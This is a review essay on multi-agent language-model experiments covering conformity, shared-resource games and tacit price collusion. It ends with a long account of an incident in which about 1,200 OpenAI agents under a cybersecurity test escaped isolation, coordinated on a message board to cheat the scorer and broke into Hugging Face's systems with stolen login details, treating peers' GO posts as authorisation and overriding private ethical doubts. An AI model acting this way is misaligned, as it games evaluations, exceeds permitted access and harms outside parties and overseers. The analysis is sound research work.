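The four agents never talked to each other. Sheshanarayana and colleagues prepared the comments in advance and showed the same ones to every model, so the comments did not reflect what the other agents had decided. Depending on the model, the agents' estimates of the group's private view were wrong 56–77% of the time. But an agent that read several misleading comments in favour of proceeding could reasonably conclude that the others wanted to proceed. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would judge real peers.

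The comments also contained arguments, which may have convinced agents regardless of what they thought of the group. Results from the other conditions suggest this happened. Six of the nine models were less accurate after the leaning comments than after the plain statement that a majority supported the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was right 62.2% of the time with the comments and 70.0% with the claimed majority. If agents had only been following the group, the plain statement should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

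Frequent misjudgments of the group's view also didn't coincide with large drops in accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged the group most often, 77.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell by only 16.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged the group least often and lost the most accuracy. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish that false beliefs about the group caused the wrong decisions.

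### Revealing the private decisions

Sheshanarayana and colleagues found that when the agents saw what the others had decided in private, they corrected most of the decisions that had been right in private but wrong in public. Mistral-Small-24B corrected all of these, Qwen2.5-7B 99.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.8%.

Llama-3.1-8B recovered least, at 62.3%. Its overall accuracy fell from 59.8% with the comments alone to 56.1% with the private decisions added. It had also done badly with neutral comments, at 57.2% compared with 72.8% in private. This small model may do worse whenever its prompt contains material from other agents.

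For the other eight models, accuracy returned to within two points of its private level. Disclosure restored the accuracy that the agents had achieved alone but barely improved on it, so counting their private decisions would have worked about as well.

Revealing the private decisions also showed the agents which answer most of their peers had chosen, and that answer was usually right, so the recovery doesn't show that the agents corrected a false belief about the group. Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong answer 61.0% of the time when told that a majority supported it. This tendency to follow the majority could also explain why the model recovered so well when the majority was right. If most private decisions had been wrong, revealing them might have spread the error.

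The anonymous poll in YS's experiment also revealed private opinions but was much less effective. In that experiment, one participant merely claimed to have held a poll, whereas in this one the prompt itself included the decisions and a statement that they were true. An administrator who wants to correct a false impression of the group may therefore do better to publish the votes through a channel the agents trust than to let one agent report them.

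### When agents choose whether to dissent

In real groups, comments aren't scripted, and an agent that disagrees can decide whether to say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, using imaginary hiring panels of five agents. All panellists read a briefing with three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each also has private notes, which bring most panellists' totals to four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. Most therefore start with the wrong choice, although the full set of notes would show them the right one. In each of three rounds, an agent publicly recommends a candidate and may share one private note. It gives its private choice in response to a separate query.

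Mansuri and colleagues model the discussion with three parameters. The first, c, is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The second, a, is the probability that an agent that does so also adopts that answer in private. The third, γ (gamma), measures how much more often agents that see dissent move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

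Suppose almost everyone is wrong. In each round, the small correct minority loses a share c × a of its members, who repeat the majority's answer and then adopt it. It gains (1 − c) × γ through the members who speak openly. The minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

c < γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55, so the correct minority can win the group over only if dissenting agents stay quiet less than about 55% of the time. If a is 0, the minority can grow at any c below 1, because agents that hide their dissent never give it up.

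Across nine language models, discussion generally helped less the more a group's rate of withheld dissent exceeded its estimated limit. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside problem sets. Telling the models that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement reduced withholding, and telling them that the team valued agreement increased it.

In a further test with four models, the software replaced each agent's public answer with its private one. This made discussion more useful only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so the replacement changed nothing. When the software instead made every agent repeat the majority answer it could see, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

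The term "withholding" is slightly misleading because Mansuri and colleagues compare an agent's public answer with its private answer from the previous round, so they also count agents that changed their minds in between. Models that reason before answering usually moved to the majority's choice in private as well as in public. Getting such agents to speak openly would do little good if they no longer disagree. These models also tended to share the notes that supported their own choice and keep back the ones that would have helped the group.

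### When private answers change more than public ones

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that some agents privately accepted a false claim but mostly avoided endorsing it publicly. Ten agents discussed a factual question, such as who wrote a particular novel, for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, each ordinary agent also answered the question in private.

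Averaged over six models, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer when there was no adversary, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. With three adversaries, agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Agents that privately had the false answer usually ignored the claim or hedged in public. Those that still had the right answer explicitly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns.

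A language model classified the public statements and may have missed some implicit endorsements, so the true difference could be smaller, but its direction is still the opposite of what YS found. The timing of the private question explains at least part of the contrast. YS recorded each agent's own view before the discussion, and that view came from a prompt that stayed the same. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recorded private decisions before the agents saw any comments, so neither study could detect whether agents privately changed their minds. Huang and colleagues asked again after every round, as did Mansuri and colleagues, and both found that private answers often changed.

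Some of the agents that went along with the group in the first two studies may therefore have been persuaded. This seems quite likely for Sheshanarayana's agents, since the comments gave them reasons to change their minds.

In all four studies, agents' public statements were sometimes a poor guide to their private answers, and the size of the difference depended heavily on the model. More capable or better-informed models aren't reliably more independent. YS found no correlation between capability and conformity. In Huang and colleagues' study, two models each answered 85% of one set of questions correctly beforehand, but under pressure from three adversaries, one dropped 25% of those correct answers and the other dropped 80%.

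### Whether a private answer is the model's real view

In YS's experiment, the prompt supplied each agent's opinion, so the private answer can't be the model's own view. An agent that privately objected to the leaf-blower rule was repeating its instructions, and the same model would have supported the rule if given one of the other four roles. The experiment shows how models handle a conflict between an assigned opinion and an apparent norm, but it can't show that they hide opinions of their own.

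The other studies asked for judgments that the prompts hadn't dictated, so their private answers are more informative. To check whether their agents were merely summarising the discussion, Huang and colleagues asked them again, this time for their own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. The new wording reduced the share of agents giving a false answer from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 but left it practically unchanged for Mistral Small 3.2.

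How an agent is asked can also determine whether it seems to be hiding its view. Mansuri and colleagues normally asked for the public and private answers in separate queries. When they asked for both in one reply, the private answer often hadn't yet moved to the majority view. The same round could therefore look like concealed dissent when the answers were requested together and like a change of mind when they were requested separately. Mansuri and colleagues do not treat either answer as a belief.

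Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity while it answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that gave in to a majority still internally represented a premise of the correct answer while stating a different answer. In the Qwen models, strengthening that representation brought the original answer back. This is some evidence that conforming doesn't erase what a model has worked out. But the model may compute the premise afresh from the question, and representing a premise isn't the same as believing it. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, also didn't seem to have settled views, because it gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

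It seems safest to treat a private answer as what the model produces in a particular context when told that its peers won't see it. With every model that Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested, private decisions were more accurate than those made after the leaning comments, so an administrator has good reason to collect the private ones first, whether or not they express beliefs.

For oversight, it matters more whether private answers predict behaviour. Suppose an agent publicly accepts outline A but privately tells the administrator that it prefers B. These experiments don't show whether it would replace A with B if the other agents could no longer see who edited the file.

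## Experiments in which agents compete for a shared resource or a market

Following the majority helps agents when they all need to use the same outline, but does harm when they need to do different things. For example, ten agents might share a computer that can run four jobs at a time, with no agent able to make the others wait. If each starts its job because the others are starting theirs, all ten jobs may stall.

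### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of situation in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week, a group of people decide separately whether to go. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains, the bar is enjoyable only if it isn't too full, and people can't coordinate in advance, so each has to predict attendance from past weeks. A prediction that everybody shares turns out to be wrong, because if everyone expects an empty bar, they all go and it fills up.

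In the version researchers have given to AI agents, a resource has capacity C. An agent that uses the resource scores +1 if no more than C agents use it, and −1 otherwise. An agent that stays away scores +1 if the resource is overloaded, and −1 if there is room.

In a hypothetical example, seven agents share a resource with a capacity of three, and two of them used it in the last round. Each agent reasons that there was room, so all seven use the resource, overload it and score −1. In the next round, each agent sees that all seven used it and stays away, so the resource goes unused and everyone scores −1 again. If exactly three had used it, those three would have scored +1 and the other four −1.

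Copies of one model are especially likely to get stuck like this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm with the same message get the lowest possible payoff when they need to choose differently, and the highest when they need to choose the same thing.

Choosing at random works better. If each of the seven agents goes with probability 3/7, average attendance is three, and the probability of an overload is

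1 − Σ C(7, a) × (3/7)^a × (4/7)^(7−a), summed over a from 0 to 3,

which is about 35%. The agents must make their random choices separately, though. If all seven followed a single random draw, average attendance would still be three, but everyone would go in 43% of rounds and nobody in the rest.

Three agents score +1 whether three or four go, although the resource is overloaded only when four go. The scoring therefore rewards correct guesses and gives the agents no direct incentive to keep the resource working.

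### Larger models in groups of three and four

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran this game 43 times with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the number of agents and the capacity, and saw recent attendance, but couldn't communicate. Many also had a personality written into their prompts, such as cautious, optimistic or inclined to follow trends.

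When four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two, a group of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three developers did so in 53.8%. If each of the four agents decided whether to use the resource by flipping a coin, they would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can do worse, but warn that the runs differed in other ways, including the mix of personalities and how the software added randomness. They report no significance test for the comparison. The evidence that both groups did worse than coin flips is stronger than the evidence that greater capability worsened the results.

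They argue that the models reason alike, so their choices move together and attendance varies more widely. This can't fully explain the result, because the larger models also asked for the resource too often, which agents can do even if their choices are unrelated. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds overloaded, average attendance was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, which is more than the two agents that can use the resource without overloading it.

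The personalities had a bigger effect than model size. In runs with three larger models and a capacity of one, three cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, about the same as agents that each tried to use it with probability 1/3. Three trend-followers overloaded it in 81% of rounds and three optimists in 89%. Three contrarians, whose prompts told them to do the opposite of most people, still overloaded it in 70%. Presumably they often made the same guess about what the majority would do, and so made the same choice themselves.

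### What the "tribes" were

The "tribes" that Mori and Johnson describe are three types of behaviour. A clustering program sorted all 154 agents into these types after the runs, so most members of a tribe had never played each other. The tribes weren't alliances, since the agents couldn't communicate and didn't know who the others were.

Opportunistic agents were the largest group, at 48.1%. They tried to get the resource in 84.5% of rounds on average and took part in an overload in 73.7%. Aggressive agents (27.3%) tried in 58.6% of rounds and got the resource more reliably. Conservative agents (24.7%) tried in only 20.0%, and their longest spell without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. The types largely reflected the prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were Opportunistic, while 58% of the cautious agents were Conservative.

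Two of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the four-agent runs with larger models, the program classed 19 of the 20 agents as Aggressive, a type whose members took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But if 72.5% of rounds overloaded, the average agent in a group of four must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The figures may come from different runs, or one of them may be wrong.

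### Two factions and a loner

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied factions in a stricter sense, but these formed only because the software was written to form them. The seven agents used six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, all with under half a billion parameters. These models can't reason about the game, and only read a string of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predict the next number. Ordinary software then adds up the probabilities of every number within the capacity.

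Call this total q. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and goes with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If q is 0.7, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and goes 70% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 goes against it and goes 30% of the time. In the most elaborate version, the agents' dispositions changed with experience, and the software grouped agents with similar dispositions and let them leave groups that did badly. The seven agents usually ended up in two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own.

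The size of the factions helps to explain when the resource overloaded. A faction of three exactly fills a capacity of three, so the resource overloads if the loner joins in, but a capacity of four has room for both. Johnson found that the more elaborate agents had almost no overloads once capacity exceeded about 60% of the group, but did worse than random choice when capacity was below about half.

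Factions reduced overloads when the resource was scarce, because they prevented all the agents from moving together, but made overloads more common when it was plentiful. In groups of 15, adding factions cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at 40% capacity and raised it by 8.9 points at 67%.

With seven agents and a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds in the version with factions, compared with about 26% if each agent had gone with probability 1/7. Agents that followed the forecasts won 84.2% of the time, which Johnson presents as some individuals profiting from collective failure. But only agents that stay away score a point in an overload, so these agents mostly won by correctly predicting that the resource would be overloaded, and they got no use out of it in those rounds.

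The title's claim about intelligence also needs qualifying. The random agents chose with probability C/N, which requires knowing both C and N, but the other agents were told neither. Johnson varied learning, diversity and grouping, not the models' capability, and relies on the study with Mori for evidence about capability. Johnson also leaves open whether agents would form such factions by themselves.

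### Talking and watching

Agents can still overcrowd a shared resource when they are able to communicate. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. Agents could message others nearby. Across ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above that limit. One agent repeatedly left to make room, but it could not make the others take a turn outside. The test was undemanding because the prompt didn't tell the agents to avoid crowding.

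Letting agents see more of each other's choices can worsen a group's results. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games, and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. Seeing more helped or made no difference in the games where agents gained by matching each other or sharing discoveries. It tended to lower the group's total score in the El Farol game and in two games where agents could gain by leaving the work to others. In one of those two, each agent chose how much to pay into a common fund, and the group did best when agents saw none of the others' payments. When they saw more, they copied each other's low payments.

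The pattern of links also mattered, mainly in those three games. Groups arranged as two close-knit clusters joined by a narrow bridge scored 13–33% below the best arrangement, perhaps because agents in each cluster reinforced one another's bad habits. This is early evidence, from one small model and only one game about crowding. It suggests that publishing every agent's choices, which helps a group settle on one outline, is a poor default when a group has to share out a scarce resource.

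### Dividing a market without an agreement

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If all the firms produce less, they can all earn more at their customers' expense, but each is tempted to produce more while the others limit their output.

Restraint among agents would help in El Farol, but in a market it can amount to collusion. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents in a Cournot market tended to cooperate rather than converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm could gain by changing only its own output.

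*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop this in a market with two firms and two products. The firms can't communicate, but they see past prices and their own market shares. They can therefore divide the market without agreeing to if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

The researchers measured collusion by comparing each run with the Nash equilibrium. One measure, concentration, is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. An even split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.82. The other, specialisation, is how unevenly a firm spreads its output between the products. Collusion counts as severe if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above its equilibrium level or specialisation is more than 150% above its own.

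### Asking firms to compete and fining them if they don't

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned firms that someone might be monitoring them, but disobeying had no consequences.

In the third, a program outside the firms monitored the market and punished signs of collusion, using fixed numerical thresholds rather than a language model's judgement. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension, during which the software set the firm's production to zero. Firms could earn relief by competing properly for several rounds.

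The table gives the results for all six pairings of models together, then for pairs of the same model. The collusion level runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
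| Average level, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average level, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average level, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without a rule, 40 with the prompt rule and 5 with enforcement. The drop from 45 to 40 could be chance, but the drop from 40 to 5 is far too large for that. Enforcement also lowered the average level of collusion in all six pairings, including the three that combined models from different developers.

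The threat of punishment alone didn't keep the firms in line. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that punishment deters a profit-seeking firm if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the program catches the firm, S is what the punishment costs it, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion earns an extra $300 and the program catches half of it, the punishment has to cost at least $600. The firm doesn't need to care about the rule itself.

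However, the third condition differed from the second in more than the fines, because under enforcement each firm also got a notice every round with its current status, its rival's status and advice to diversify. No runs included the notices without the fines, so the advice may account for some of the improvement. The program also monitored much the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would look less collusive whether or not its customers paid less.

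### When a prompt is enough

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) helps to separate the effect of fines from the effect of advice. Two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices, and the software deducted a penalty from their profits when prices stayed high. The sellers saw the lower profits but were not told the rule. Garra's collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, averaged 0.569 with no intervention, 0.242 when the prompt included a warning about monitoring, and 0.080 with the hidden penalty. So a penalty can reduce collusion without any advice, although there were only seven runs per condition.

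In the same experiment, rewording the sellers' goal lowered prices more than either the warning or the penalty did. The sellers described above were told to avoid anything that undermined profitability. When a different prompt pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales volume, the index was −0.166 before any intervention.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found an even larger effect. When two sellers running GPT-5-mini aimed for long-term profit, their prices were 57% above the competitive level. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to 29% below that level. Each figure comes from five runs, but the difference is far larger than the variation between runs.

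The same model colluded slightly more when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave it a rule. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A seller can avoid collusion by cutting its price. In the Cournot market, the rule prohibited firms from specialising but also told them to maximise their own profit, and a firm that makes one product more cheaply has a reason to concentrate on it even without colluding. Prompt rules can work, but their effect depends on the model, the wording and whether the rule conflicts with the agent's other goals, so it is hard to predict without testing.

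### What an outside enforcer can do

An agent that is asked to follow a rule decides each time whether and how to apply it, and its owner can remove the request. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little incentive to tell their agents not to collude, and that regulators may be unable to check. An enforced rule depends less on the agent's cooperation, because the software deducts the fine from the agent's profits whether or not the agent accepts the rule.

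A fined agent can pay and carry on, but a suspended firm can't produce anything, whatever it decides, because the software sets its production to zero. Suspension is therefore control in the strict sense. The enforcer also avoids the problem of the lone punisher, because it needs no allies and loses nothing by punishing.

The rule can be enforced because every sale goes through the simulated market. In a decentralised network, agents might be able to trade elsewhere, or return under a new identity after a suspension. To enforce the rule there, someone would have to run a marketplace that agents couldn't easily avoid and decide who counts as a participant. That would give the network a central authority, at least for trade.

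Two-firm markets may also exaggerate the need for enforcement. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, which used a different model, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion broke down in the largest group without any rule. However, an enforcer in a large market would have to watch more firms, which would have more ways to coordinate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that larger groups and firms that can talk to each other still need to be tested.

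*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which agents voted on rules that software then enforced. This arrangement raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was fatal.

Agents may also avoid enforcement if they can. *PAVE* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the first group and cooperated, while reasoning models consistently chose the second and exploited it.

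## What about 1,200 agents did on a shared message board

The fines in the simulated Cournot market worked because software collected them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI made rules for each other without any software to enforce them. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. They used this message board to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

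*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. The other agents couldn't read that reasoning, so it was private in the sense used here. Observers of a real network can rarely compare what agents tell the group with what they write for themselves.

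### One problem and one mistake in common

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, some of them impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction used the board, and most of those were stuck. A general way to pass an impossible task would have helped all the stuck agents, so they had a common interest that agents choosing between outlines A and B may lack.

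Within hours the agents could work out the expected answers, but they also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. The published version of the test includes such a check, but OpenAI's version did not. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on a way around a check that didn't exist. Because they had relied on the same published description, their agreement was little better evidence than one agent's reading of it.

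### How the board grew

An agent stuck on an impossible task started the board late on July 8 by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board was already about five hours old, but the new one soon became much more popular. Nobody had the authority to choose between them. Agents may have gone where others were posting, much as the agents in the naming game settled on one letter.

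By the end of July 13, the board held about 70,000 messages that the researchers could classify, not counting files. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and 10% reported results. Only 5% were plans, assignments, holds and similar attempts to coordinate, and the rest were automatic logs. The researchers sorted messages by their wording, so an assignment phrased as a question would count as a question. Even so, the agents seem to have sent far more messages to share information than to direct each other.

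As the board filled up, agents had trouble finding replies. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created its own, apparently independently, and asked others to leave their replies there. The first reply came about five hours after that. The idea then spread when an agent looked into another agent's mailbox and copied the idea for its own, which collected 124 entries. By July 13, agents had used mailboxes for more than 19,000 messages.

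These personal mailboxes made messages easier to find without hiding them from the group, since any agent could open any mailbox.

### How far one agent could direct the others

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and much more of its working budget left. The founder sent this agent, whose name began with PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest), a file of notes and passed on its research. PHASEONE thought that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, so it began to hand out assignments, although nobody had elected it.

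PHASEONE sent hundreds of assignments, but other agents sent most of the assignments on the board, even when PHASEONE was busiest. PHASEONE's share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, and averaged about 10% while it was active. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two methods of identifying an assignment.

PHASEONE's influence extended beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed part of it on. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to nearly 50%.

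One of PHASEONE's projects was to find out how the scoring worked. An agent called 49903 had suggested a way to do this, and several agents had tried it with limited success. PHASEONE read their reports and assigned two agents, and later a third, to continue the research and find volunteers. One volunteer got technical help from about half a dozen others, and its experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer. PHASEONE didn't need to know the volunteer or the helpers for this to work.

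But PHASEONE couldn't stop another agent's process, reduce its budget or change its score. It also didn't lead the group's largest project, the attack on Hugging Face. The main coordinators of that attack were other agents, including JAN183411, which had made an important breakthrough. PHASEONE sent some assignments in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, but seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection.

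No agent controlled the board either. Some tried to edit or delete messages, but Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed.

Control in the strict sense seems to have come from outside the network. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The researchers think an external process probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, but this is weak evidence that the remaining agents depended on the coordinators, because the board had also lost many ordinary members and the attack had yielded little that the agents could use.

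### Recruiters and promises

PHASEONE also assigned some long-running agents to be recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would inform the group but might ruin their own results. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

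An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its private reasoning, KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, though the researchers couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

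KAM1196A could have refused. Agent 49903 had prepared its own risky experiment for the scoring project, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its score too high. The other agents had no way to make it continue.

The argument that persuaded volunteers was also wrong. If the scorer didn't check where an answer came from, an agent that had seen the answer could still have passed by submitting it. The recruiters seem to have believed what they told the volunteers, so the case shows that honest but mistaken peers can talk an agent out of something it values.

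Public reports limited the damage in some cases. When one agent agreed to try a risky test and then fell silent, others warned the whole board within about ten minutes not to repeat it. Another agent predicted the next wave of system restarts from very little evidence, and others quickly showed it was wrong. The belief about the scorer lasted much longer, perhaps because agents could see restarts but learned almost nothing about the scoring before their own runs ended.

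### Rules that nobody enforced

The agents shared files and computers and could easily spoil each other's work, so they developed a few conventions. An agent wrote HOLD to ask others to pause, STOP to ask them to stop, and VETO to object to a proposed action. They called the agent responsible for a shared file or piece of work its owner. No software enforced these conventions.

One team had a file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but wasn't sure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D couldn't tell whether B had crashed or was only slow, which is the central difficulty in Fischer and colleagues' theorem. D remembered that a teammate had once waited a while and then made an emergency replacement. It tested its copy, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected.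 B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and made no changes to the file.

The countdown worked as a time limit, and announcing it gave a slow owner the chance to object. Another agent announced a plan with higher stakes in the same way and promised to stop if anyone vetoed it, but it waited only about 40 seconds, got no reply, and went ahead. Agents read the board between other tasks, so most of them had probably not seen the proposal in time to object.

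Agents often respected holds. According to OpenAI, when JAN183411 asked the whole group to hold while it prepared the next step of the attack, others decided to wait for its signal. Another agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and still chose to keep to it. But an agent that had posted a HOLD found that somebody had changed its shared work anyway, and it couldn't tell whether the change was careless or malicious. Another agent complained that a peer was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause. The group had no penalty for breaking a hold or for blocking the queue.

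A veto did stop one plan. An agent had gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might count as manipulating a person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto, and another agent vetoed the email. Although the second agent objected to deceiving a Hugging Face user, it appears to be the same one that had found the login details used in the attack on the company's systems.

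This veto worked because the agent had asked for it and was willing to accept it. The same deference could also lead an agent to set aside its own doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to grant that permission, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

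### What a signature proved

Any agent could post under any name. Early on July 13, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent, and set off an action that nobody had intended. CDA23, an agent coordinating much of the work that day, then announced that future GO messages would need a signature.

To sign messages, an agent creates two matching keys. It publishes one with its name and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the text of each message, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. All 19 keys appeared within about two hours and twenty minutes. This convention spread much faster than the mailboxes had, probably because the impersonation had shown everyone why they needed it.

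A valid signature proves that a message came from whoever holds the matching secret key, but not that the name belonged to the holder, because no outside authority had vouched for any of the keys. One agent could also have published several keys under different names, as in a Sybil attack.

Even a correctly identified agent might have no right to give the order it signed. CDA23 could prove that it had written a GO message, but its authority to approve an action depended on whether the other agents accepted it. Some agents may have overlooked the difference between proving identity and having authority. One considered verifying a signature but apparently didn't. It ran the script it had received and reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

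### How nearly everyone joined one project

When the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, 533 active agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon took part in the attack. Participation was about 20% when one agent reproduced an early breakthrough and posted the result, and it rose rapidly over the following hours. Some agents may have taken part only briefly. The 90% figure excludes agents that had left the board earlier, including any that left because they disapproved of what they saw.

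The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
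| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so orders don't seem to have been the main reason for joining. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and what an agent writes may not fully explain why it acts. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and mainly hoped to find something they could share.

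The jump from 20% to over 90% looks like one of Granovetter's cascades. Some agents did follow their peers. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the same rise could have occurred if each agent had read about the breakthrough and independently decided it was useful. Copies of one model with the same problem would probably reach that decision at about the same time. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to share the breakthrough while hiding how many agents had joined.

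A public result seems to have mattered most when others could use it immediately. In another project, at least three agents found a working method before the agent whose version spread. That later agent posted a package with instructions, which the earlier ones don't appear to have done, though the researchers aren't sure that this is why its version spread.

Agents often shared even when they gained nothing from it. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and noticed no agents that exploited others' work without contributing. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had finished using it, partly because the method might stop working if other agents rushed to use it. Crowding could therefore discourage sharing, but there is little sign that it often did.

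### Private doubts and rare refusals

Many agents recognised in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's computers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details.

This resembles the experiments in which agents privately opposed a norm but publicly followed it. It isn't clear evidence of pluralistic ignorance, though, because nobody measured what the agents thought about each other's views. Many also had their own reason to join, and could have wanted the information while knowing the attack was wrong.

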